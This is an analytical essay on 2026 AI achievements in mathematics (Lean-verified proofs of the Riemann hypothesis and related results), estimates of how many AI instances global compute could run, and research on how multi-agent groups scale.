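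Riemann connected the primes to a formula now called the zeta function. The error in estimating how many primes there are below a given number depends on where this function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line in the plane. There are infinitely many of these zeros, and computers had checked trillions of them without finding an exception. Mathematicians had known since the 1890s that they were all less than half a unit from the line, but had not been able to replace one half with any smaller fixed number.

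Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was very quick in 2026. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. By October, an OpenAI proof had shown that no zero is more than 3/8 of a unit from the line, which Aaronson thought already gave most of what number theorists wanted from the full hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts worked through that proof and understood it. Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis he had produced with the company's model Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

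Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Volunteers checked the code within about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed. First, the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct. It came from Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics, and experts had already vetted it. Second, the code compiled without errors on dozens of people's machines. Third, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement and not an easier one with the same name. Fourth, several independently written checkers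 accepted the proof. Two of these checkers came with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

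No human proof of comparable importance has been checked so thoroughly so soon. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, had a gap that he missed.

The Riemann result, however, is a less clear case of AI outdoing people than the October results. Alpöge, an expert who had wanted to solve the problem since his student days, worked with Claude for months. By his own account, he chose the starting ideas, and Claude then went far beyond him in areas he did not know well. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof seems to have needed his expertise, unlike other recent AI results. The solution therefore came from a model working with one of the very few people who could have filled his role.

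Someone may also have been close to a proof without AI. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted *Hurried Announcement* (2026), with a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo that used no AI. Vakil's colleague Brian Conrad had been checking it for months, and they had planned to spend a year polishing it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the 940-page draft (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). If Masullo can repair the draft, one person will have reached the same theorem at almost the same time. Otherwise, the episode will be another example of AI checking mathematics faster than the best human readers.

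### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

An ordinary sphere is a two-dimensional surface, since two numbers, such as latitude and longitude, locate any point on it. Mathematicians also study spheres with more dimensions. Two spaces are topologically the same if the points of one can be matched with the points of the other without tearing. They are smoothly the same if the matching also introduces no creases, so that calculus works the same way on both. In 1956 John Milnor surprised the field by finding seven-dimensional spaces that are topologically but not smoothly the same as the sphere. Such spaces are called exotic spheres.

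The Poincaré conjecture, in its general topological form, is that any space with certain basic properties of a sphere is topologically a sphere. Stephen Smale proved it for five or more dimensions in 1961, Michael Freedman for four in 1982, and Grigori Perelman for three in 2002 and 2003 (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof*, 2026). That left open the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was that no exotic spheres exist in four dimensions.

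In six papers dated December 4, 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture in two ways. One disproof uses monopoles, which are solutions to equations that mathematicians borrowed from particle physics. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had invented a few years earlier. A lasagna module is an algebraic object that mathematicians can calculate from the knots and surfaces inside a four-dimensional space. Two spaces that match smoothly must have the same lasagna module, so if their modules differ, the spaces do not match smoothly.

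The Lean proof follows the monopole route and establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists. The papers conclude that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The lasagna route has no Lean proof yet, and Morrison joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that it might therefore be nonsense. Morrison has started formalising it and invited others to use their AI systems on the missing parts.

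### What people contributed

Much of this work rests on human mathematics. In the work on lasagna modules, for example, the model completed a programme that Morrison had helped to develop. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought that the Riemann proof drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that the OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős conjecture in May had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

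That seems fair, since the whole field had the same literature and had not found the proofs. It is less clear how hard the field had tried. Ambitious mathematicians often avoid the most famous problems because years of work may produce nothing, so only a few people may have been working seriously on the Riemann hypothesis at any one time. Much of the work over those 167 years of failure was done occasionally by individuals, rather than as part of a large organised effort.

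People also chose the problems. Riemann, Khot and others had found questions that were precise and important, which is an achievement in itself. We also need to know how many problems the models attempted, because a list of successes doesn't show the success rate. If a model tries 5,000 open problems and solves 400, it has done something extraordinary, but it has also failed 92 per cent of the time. Some well-known problems remained unsolved. In late November, Aaronson named P versus NP as the biggest one left. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

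The October results involved much less human guidance than Alpöge's work. OpenAI said it got most of them by giving a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The most striking evidence that AI can beat a research field therefore comes mainly from individual agents, though a single agent can still use a great deal of computing. This is better evidence that AI reasoning has improved than that many copies reason well together.

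Computational Complexity (2026) reports that hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described the progress he and Alpöge had made, building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Rumours spread about where OpenAI's proof had come from. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger version of the result.

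It also exposed a weakness in how people use Lean. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes argument with its Lean code and found that the two proofs differ. The theorem is still true, because Lean checked the code. But a mathematician who studies the written version to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument nobody has verified.

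### Where AI still falls short

Models of the same generation as the systems that produced these proofs still do worse than ordinary professionals at ordinary work. In the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as product design and video animation, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the paid professional's work. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

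That is a huge improvement in 13 months, but the best model still fell short on nearly three projects in five. The standard was the work of a single freelancer, which is far lower than the standard a team would set. Freelance work also has no equivalent of Lean. An agent can try a thousand approaches to a proof and discard the 999 that fail to compile, but it can't run a program to find out whether a client will like an animation.

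*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests models on 544 questions that, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, are easy for people. The researchers built them from questions that some model had previously got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

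Small error rates add up over a long job. If a task had fifty steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of success, and nothing caught the mistakes, the task would succeed only about 22 per cent of the time. Good agents do catch many of their mistakes. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

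AI systems can settle questions that had been open for decades and still have a time horizon of only twenty-seven hours, partly because METR's tasks are mostly about software and OpenAI's mathematical model was not public. A time horizon also measures how reliably a model completes a type of task, whereas a famous conjecture needs solving only once. The proofs show the best that AI can do when it has a perfect way to recognise success, and the other tests are a better guide to what an employer would typically get.

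### Is solving problems the right test?

On September 11, 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

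Mathematicians value hard problems partly for what they must invent to solve them. Work on Fermat's Last Theorem produced whole areas of mathematics that turned out to matter much more than the theorem. If a machine returns the answer as 17 million lines of code, people get the theorem without those by-products. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, so Alpöge's code does not qualify.

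Their definition would exclude some well-established mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases that nobody could check by hand. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages across hundreds of papers, and very few people have ever understood all of it. Mathematicians complained about both proofs but still use the results. They had also published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption, whether or not anyone can follow Alpöge's code.

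The medallists' objection is a good one against the way companies have used these problems, and it may well be right about the harm, but it is weaker against the claim that AI can out-reason a research field. Finding a valid argument that the field had missed is reasoning, even if the explanation is terrible. Understanding may also come later. Experts have already worked through the October proof about the zeta function's zeros, though Aaronson expects the same job to take years for the full Riemann hypothesis. Tao ranks proofs by how well people have digested them, and puts Alpöge's at the far end of the scale. Nobody has shown that an AI system can do the rest of a mathematician's work as well as it proves theorems, including deciding which questions deserve decades of effort and building a theory that other people want to use.

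### Scoring the record

If surpassing humanity means doing more total thinking, these results can't settle the question. They came from a tiny share of the world's AI systems, and there is no agreed way to measure thinking. Researchers can at least estimate how many instances can run and how much text they produce.

AI has passed the best individual in much of mathematics and theoretical computer science. For example, a model found the Unique Games proof before Moshkovitz and Minzer, who are among the leading experts on the subject. But on most freelance projects, the best model on the Remote Labor Index still does worse work than a competent professional.

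The comparison with the best team is closer. AI has outperformed several research fields on precise problems with checkable answers, and OpenAI's model took weeks where researchers had taken decades. A well-funded group of several hundred specialists might also have succeeded if it had worked on Unique Games for ten years, but nobody assembled one. Nobody has run a comparable test in engineering, medicine or government either, and no system tested so far comes close to the breadth that an artificial superintelligence would need.

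On this record, AI has not surpassed human civilisation. The models started with centuries of mathematics and worked on questions that people had asked. Their results were credible because of Lean and Mathlib, which thousands of people had built and vetted. Models trained only on historical texts start with less knowledge, but they have rediscovered very little so far.

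## How many AI instances could run at once?

Whether AI does more total thinking than humanity depends partly on how many instances the world's computers can run. AI companies don't publish that number, and it would mean little without knowing the speed and ability of each instance. Researchers therefore usually convert computing power into human-equivalent workers, where one worker is the amount of AI needed to do as much of a given kind of work as one person. The three common conversion methods can produce estimates for the same company that differ by a factor of several hundred.

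### Dividing by the brain

One method treats the brain as a computer and divides the available computing by what one brain uses:

workers = FLOP available per day ÷ (FLOP per second per brain × 86,400 seconds)

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI used for inference could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. A common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. Dividing the chips' daily total by the brain's gives about 116,000 AI workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

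The estimate of the brain's computing power is the weakest part of this calculation. Neurons don't do arithmetic, so researchers have to guess how many operations a computer would need to match them. Some use 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which raises the estimate from 100,000 workers to a million. The method also assumes that AI software uses each operation as efficiently as the brain does on every kind of task, and it treats each worker as a brain that runs nonstop. If a worker means someone who works eight hours a day, the same chips are equal to about 350,000 workers.

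### Dividing by tokens

Epoch AI's preferred method leaves out the brain and compares amounts of text:

workers = tokens the AI produces per day ÷ tokens one person's working day requires

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output from computing power and from ChatGPT's traffic. GPT-5, the company's main model at the time, probably used between 50 and 300 billion weights to produce each token. Each weight takes about two operations, so a token required 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and 10²⁵ FLOP a day would produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Businesses that connect their own software to the model might add a quarter to that. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

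The number of tokens a person's working day requires is harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens is equivalent to a day's work by about 80 million people, but only if a token from GPT-5 achieves as much as a token of human thought.

On software tasks, an AI token usually achieves less than a token's worth of human thought. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a METR task that takes a skilled person an hour, while a person thinks about 30,000 tokens' worth in that time. Eight hours of such work would take GPT-5 between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would match the work of 2.4 million to 24 million skilled people over eight hours.

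Epoch AI's headline figure of 7 million is the median after combining these two ways of valuing a token, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Estimates in the tens of millions are based on the same 19 trillion tokens but attribute more work to each one. Epoch AI also describes its estimate as about 500 times the brain method's, but 7 million is only about 70 times as large. A ratio of 500 fits a figure of around 50 million.

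Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but OpenAI could not have replaced seven million employees. The estimate covers only work that GPT-5 could do, and there were many tasks it could not do with any number of tokens. Using the chips this way would also have left none to answer ChatGPT's users. GPT-5 was cheap for the work it could do. An hour of debugging cost $1 to $10 in tokens, compared with $50 to $100 in pay for an engineer.

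### Dividing by the cost of training

The third method starts from the computing that a developer needs to train a model, and asks how long the same amount could run it:

total running time = FLOP used in training ÷ FLOP per second to run one copy

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this calculation in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He imagined that the first AI able to do any remote job would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

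The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If the developer's machines did the training in three months, they could run about 1.3 billion copies at once. Running those copies for three months would use as much computing as the training did.

Karnofsky's figure is now mainly of historical interest because it is for a hypothetical model that would take nearly 50,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-4. The method still works with more ordinary numbers. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, while producing a token takes about two, so the computing used to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could produce about 60 trillion. At 240,000 tokens per working day, that is 250 million days of work, or a year's work for a million people. At the rate GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks, it is a year's work for only 30,000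 to 300,000 people.

Amodei's forecast of millions of fast copies uses the same method. One million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed would equal 10 to 100 million people thinking at normal speed.

### Why the answers differ so much

Part of the gap comes from differences in how much work a token represents. Current models write long chains of reasoning that users never see, and much of this text explores dead ends or checks earlier steps. A model that produces ten times as much text as a person may therefore just be less efficient. On other tasks the model is more efficient. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 could translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. A single conversion rate between tokens and hours of work therefore can't be right for both debugging and translation.

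The rest comes from the hardware. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, which a FLOP count leaves out. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights.

The speed of the arithmetic limits how fast the model can read a prompt. When the model writes, the chips have to fetch its weights from memory again for every token. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so each fetch takes a little under a thousandth of a second. The arithmetic for one user's token takes far less time.

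Operators get around this by batching, which means fetching the weights once and using them to produce a token for each of many users. In theory, if 100 users share the rack, each gets about 1,100 tokens a second. With 870 users, each gets about 770, so total output rises sixfold while each user loses less than a third of their speed. Beyond that number of users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding more slows everyone down without raising total output.

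Users can share the weights, but each needs a separate context. To write each token, the rack also has to fetch the stored results of processing that user's text, which grow with the text's length. An agent working on a large program needs a lot of context, so it takes up much more of the rack than a request for a recipe does.

Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match measured performance, then applied it to all the chips of this generation (Blackwell) that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for three lengths of input, each followed by 1,000 tokens of output. Dividing each estimate by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users will accept, gives the number of instances. The last column uses GPT-5's figure of 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, which is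 reasonable because Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 5 to 54 million |

The same chips running the same model could support 14 million or 570 million instances, depending only on how much input each one processes. The lower two rows are the better guide to agents, since the average coding request has about 25,000 tokens of input and long sessions can go well past 128,000. Epoch AI assumes the model processes every request from scratch, but operators can often store an agent's processed context between steps, which would raise the numbers in the bottom row.

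### A million copies at fifty times human speed

The operator can also choose between more copies and faster ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depends heavily on this choice. Its fictional company automates its own AI research and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that the company could then run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power.

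That equals 50 million people thinking at normal speed. Because the copies run around the clock, it also equals 150 million people working eight hours a day. The detailed forecast gives a smaller number, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. By Dean's measure of human thinking, ten words a second, those copies run at about 32 times human speed and equal only 19 million people. Both conversions measure only how much the copies think, though each copy is supposed to be cleverer than any person.

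In Dean's example, a thousand specialised chips running a model with 10 trillion weights could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy in the second setup runs 30 times faster, but the total output is about 15 times lower. The faster setup could suit a long proof in which each step depends on the last, but work poorly for answering customers' emails.

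The company in the scenario uses only 6 per cent of its computing to run these researchers, because using more would leave them too little for experiments. That 6 per cent is about a million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it from the number of operations a chip can perform in theory, and warns that performance in practice can differ.

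The hardware forecast has been close so far. Dean expected the world to have about 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million of those were running.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has found its other predictions less accurate. In February, its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as forecast, with computing mostly on schedule. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI's speed-up of research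 is five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

None of this directly tests the figure of a million copies. Dean assumed that during 2027 better algorithms would shrink the most intelligent model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion, while its ability rose from that of an ordinary researcher to far beyond any person's. If a superintelligent model needed 20 trillion weights instead, the same chips could run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed.

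### The count in 2026

Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, assuming the company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing that year went to inference. If half of that total, 870,000 H100-equivalents, were used for inference, OpenAI could deploy about 13 million digital workers with no improvement in efficiency.

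OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running worldwide. In *Compute as People*, the blogger Milkweed uses the cost of METR's tasks and the price of renting chips to estimate that half an hour on an H100 does about as much as an hour of expert work, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, or about 1 per cent of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

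At the same rate, 16 million H100-equivalents could do the work of 32 million people. Since people work eight-hour days and chips can run for 24 hours, the total triples to about 100 million, or a tenth of all knowledge workers. The number of chips has risen since then. In July 2026 The New York Times, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), reported that Epoch AI counted about 20 million AI chips in data centres and that the number should double roughly every nine months. At that pace, the stock in December 2026 would be about two and a half times the stock a year earlier, enough to do the work of roughly 240 million people. These totals assume that every AI chip in the world does only this work, but many are used to train models or recommend videos.

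What the chips actually produce is a better guide to how much AI is thinking now. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. That is 432 trillion a day, but most of these are tokens that models read. If they read eight tokens for every one they write, which is the ratio Epoch AI assumes for Google, they write about 48 trillion a day:

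- 48 trillion ÷ 240,000 = 200 million workers, if a token is worth as much as a token of human thought
- 48 trillion ÷ 800,000 to 8 million = 6 to 60 million workers, at GPT-5's rate on software tasks

AI output in the first half of 2026 equalled that of between 0.6 and 20 per cent of the world's knowledge workers. The true figure was probably near the lower end, because a lot of the text was search summaries and other short answers from small, cheap models. By this measure, AI was still doing much less total thinking than people.

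The amount is rising fast, though sources report different growth rates. Epoch AI found that Google's total and the worldwide total had both been growing about tenfold a year. More recently, Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that traffic from customers who connect their own software to Google's models had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 530 million a second. It had risen by 40 per cent in three months, a pace equivalent to slightly less than fourfold a year. This traffic is only part of Google's total, so the figure doesn't show that growth in the total has slowed.

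### If the growth continues

If effective compute kept growing at its recent rate of tenfold a year, which is far from certain, it would be 10¹⁰ times larger after a decade. If all of it went into running more copies of the same model, 7 million workers would become 70 million billion, or nearly 9 million for every person alive. That is hard to believe, but even a much shorter period of growth would matter.

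MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold. For the fall in cost, they compare GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, with a model that beat it on a widely used test less than three years later for about $0.04. Starting from 7 million workers, 25-fold growth gives 175 million after one year and 4.4 billion after two. By contrast, the total effort of human researchers grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

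The tenfold fall in costs is the less certain of the two trends. A small model that matches an older one on a test of general knowledge may still do worse on a long job. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that the efficiency of running models improves about as fast as effective training compute, which grows by more than tenfold a year. But in a calculation they include for language models, halving running costs takes four times the effective training compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in effective training compute would cut running costs only about 3.2-fold, and the AI population would grow eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

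If their number grew 25-fold a year, 7 million AI workers would pass one billion, the number of human knowledge workers, after about a year and a half. Even at eightfold growth, it would take less than two and a half years. They could still do only what the original model could do, so passing a billion would not mean that AI could take over all knowledge work.

Both rates hold only if developers use their gains to run more copies of a model no better than today's. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, most users want something close to the best model available, and better models often cost more to run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi's maker charges close to its costs. If so, GPT-5.5 took nearly four times as much computing per token, and the same chips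 could run only about a quarter as many instances of it as of Kimi K2.6.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a company that can run the equivalent of 10 million workers on its current model could run 34 million a year later. If better algorithms also cut the computing the model needs to a tenth, it could run 340 million. But if the company switched to a new model that needed five times as much computing for each day's work as the old one had at the start, it could run only 6.8 million.

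Nobody outside the AI companies knows how quickly the most advanced models are becoming cheaper to run. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability progress separately, and finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself.

How many copies of the best models run will also depend on demand. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year at current prices, roughly three times as fast as the supply from a model of fixed size, so it expects prices for the largest models to rise. Companies would then use them mainly for their most valuable work, such as programming, while everyone else used smaller models that improve quickly. A company with enough chips to run either 340 million copies of last year's model or 6.8 million of this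 year's would have to decide which group could get more done.

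## Does adding instances make the group more capable?

The choice between many copies of an old model and fewer copies of a better one depends on whether extra copies just finish a job sooner or can solve problems that one copy could not. A thousand instances can translate a thousand chapters in the time one instance takes to translate one, but the translation will be no better. Speed alone would not take AI past the best human teams, because if one instance can't solve a problem, its copies may not be able to either.

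### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use many instances on a hard problem is to let each one try it separately. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call coverage, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the probability p that an attempt succeeds is 0.001. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. One instance that made 5,000 attempts in a row would have the same chance as 5,000 instances making one attempt each, so the group's advantage is that it finishes the attempts 5,000 times faster.

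This calculation depends on two conditions. One is that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that a model always solves one problem in every 1,000 and never solves the other 999. For a problem picked at random, the first attempt still has a 0.001 chance of success, but the next 4,999 add nothing because they all end the same way as the first. Real models fall between these two cases, so their average success rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts will help.

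The other condition is that someone can recognise the right answer. If a checker accepts every correct answer but also one in 100 wrong answers, then from 1,000 attempts with p at 0.001, it would pass about one correct answer and ten wrong ones. Lean largely removes this problem for formal proofs.

A group without a checker can vote on the answer. If each instance answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of 101 instances will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each instance is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

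### When copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) use a formula from survey statistics to measure how much this matters. In a survey, ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do, because family members often agree.

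Let each agent's result have variance σ², and let each pair of results have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of N results then has variance σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. The average of n independent results has variance σ² / n. The effective number of agents is the n that makes these two variances equal:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.2, ten agents count as 3.6 independent ones, a hundred count as 4.8, and a million count as 5. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many agents join. Reducing ρ to 0.1 would double that limit to ten, while adding another million agents with ρ at 0.2 would make almost no difference.

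The limit applies to groups that average their answers or vote. It matters less when a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer, because then only one attempt has to succeed, even if all the others fail in the same way. With such a checker, a million copies could solve a problem that they would get wrong by voting.

### Experiments with small groups

The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann found more than a century ago that people pull less hard on a rope in a group than they do alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna looked for a similar effect in groups of 1 to 30 AI agents. The agents answered multiple-choice questions from difficult academic subjects (MMLU-Hard), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and arithmetic word problems (GSM-Hard). Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate version, it read the other agents' answers before revising. In two comparison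 versions, it read either its own previous answer or, as a placebo, answers to unrelated questions.

Because agents might agree more or less in larger groups, Bertalanič and Fortuna let the correlation depend on group size:

ρ = c × N⁻ᵝ

If β is 0, the correlation stays at c and the effective number levels off at 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Values of c and β estimated from groups of up to five agents predicted the results for groups of up to 30 with an average error of 5 to 12 per cent.

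Debate made the agents' answers much more alike. On the word problems, 30 debating copies of Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, gave answers about as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents. When the copies reviewed only their own work, they were equivalent to about 6 independent agents, and that number was still rising slowly as copies were added. If that trend continued far beyond the group sizes tested, a million copies would be equivalent to roughly a hundred independent agents.

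Accuracy on the word problems rose from about 10 per cent to between 26 and 28 per cent, but copies that reread only their own answers improved slightly more than copies that debated. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the gain came from reconsidering the problem, not from what other agents wrote. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent.

The table shows the most independent agents that a debating group of any size could be worth, which is 1/c.

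| Questions | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Three different small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| GPQA | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The larger model has lower limits, partly because better models agree more often on the right answer. If 30 agents all answer correctly, their answers have no variety, but more variety would mean that some were wrong. The low limits therefore mean that extra copies add little on questions like these, not that larger models work badly in groups. Mixing three model families raised the limit on all three tests, but never to three agents.

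Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, studied the benefits of mixing different kinds of agents. They ran groups of 2 to 16 agents on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. Some groups used one model with identical instructions. Others used different models, different personas (such as "an expert mathematician"), or both. Sixteen identical agents, answering by vote, got 65.3 per cent of the answers right on average. Two agents with different models and personas got 67.7 per cent, and the best mixed group got 76.9 per cent. Groups with different personas but the same model needed eight agents to match the 16 identical ones.

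Yang and colleagues explain this using effective channels, which are independent lines of reasoning about the problem. Four agents that solve a problem with the same algebra provide about one channel, even if they word it differently, but they provide more if some use geometry or numerical estimates instead. If each new channel reveals a share α of the information still missing, K channels together reveal 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ of the total. With α at 0.3, two channels reveal 51 per cent and ten reveal 97 per cent. Even diverse groups therefore have diminishing returns, and in these experiments they gained little beyond about eight agents.

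These scores may overstate the advantage of diversity. Yang and colleagues compared the mixed groups with the average of three single-model groups, so a mixed group could win partly because it contained the best of the three models. To show collective intelligence in the sense of the Superminds Test, a mixed group would have to beat its best member.

Adding agents can also make a group worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss each question for three rounds. Every copy read the whole conversation so far, and the first copy then wrote the final answer. With models of 7 or 8 billion weights, accuracy only fell as the group grew. With models about ten times larger, it typically rose to a peak and then fell. On abstract algebra, for example, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights scored 61 per cent with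 two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight.

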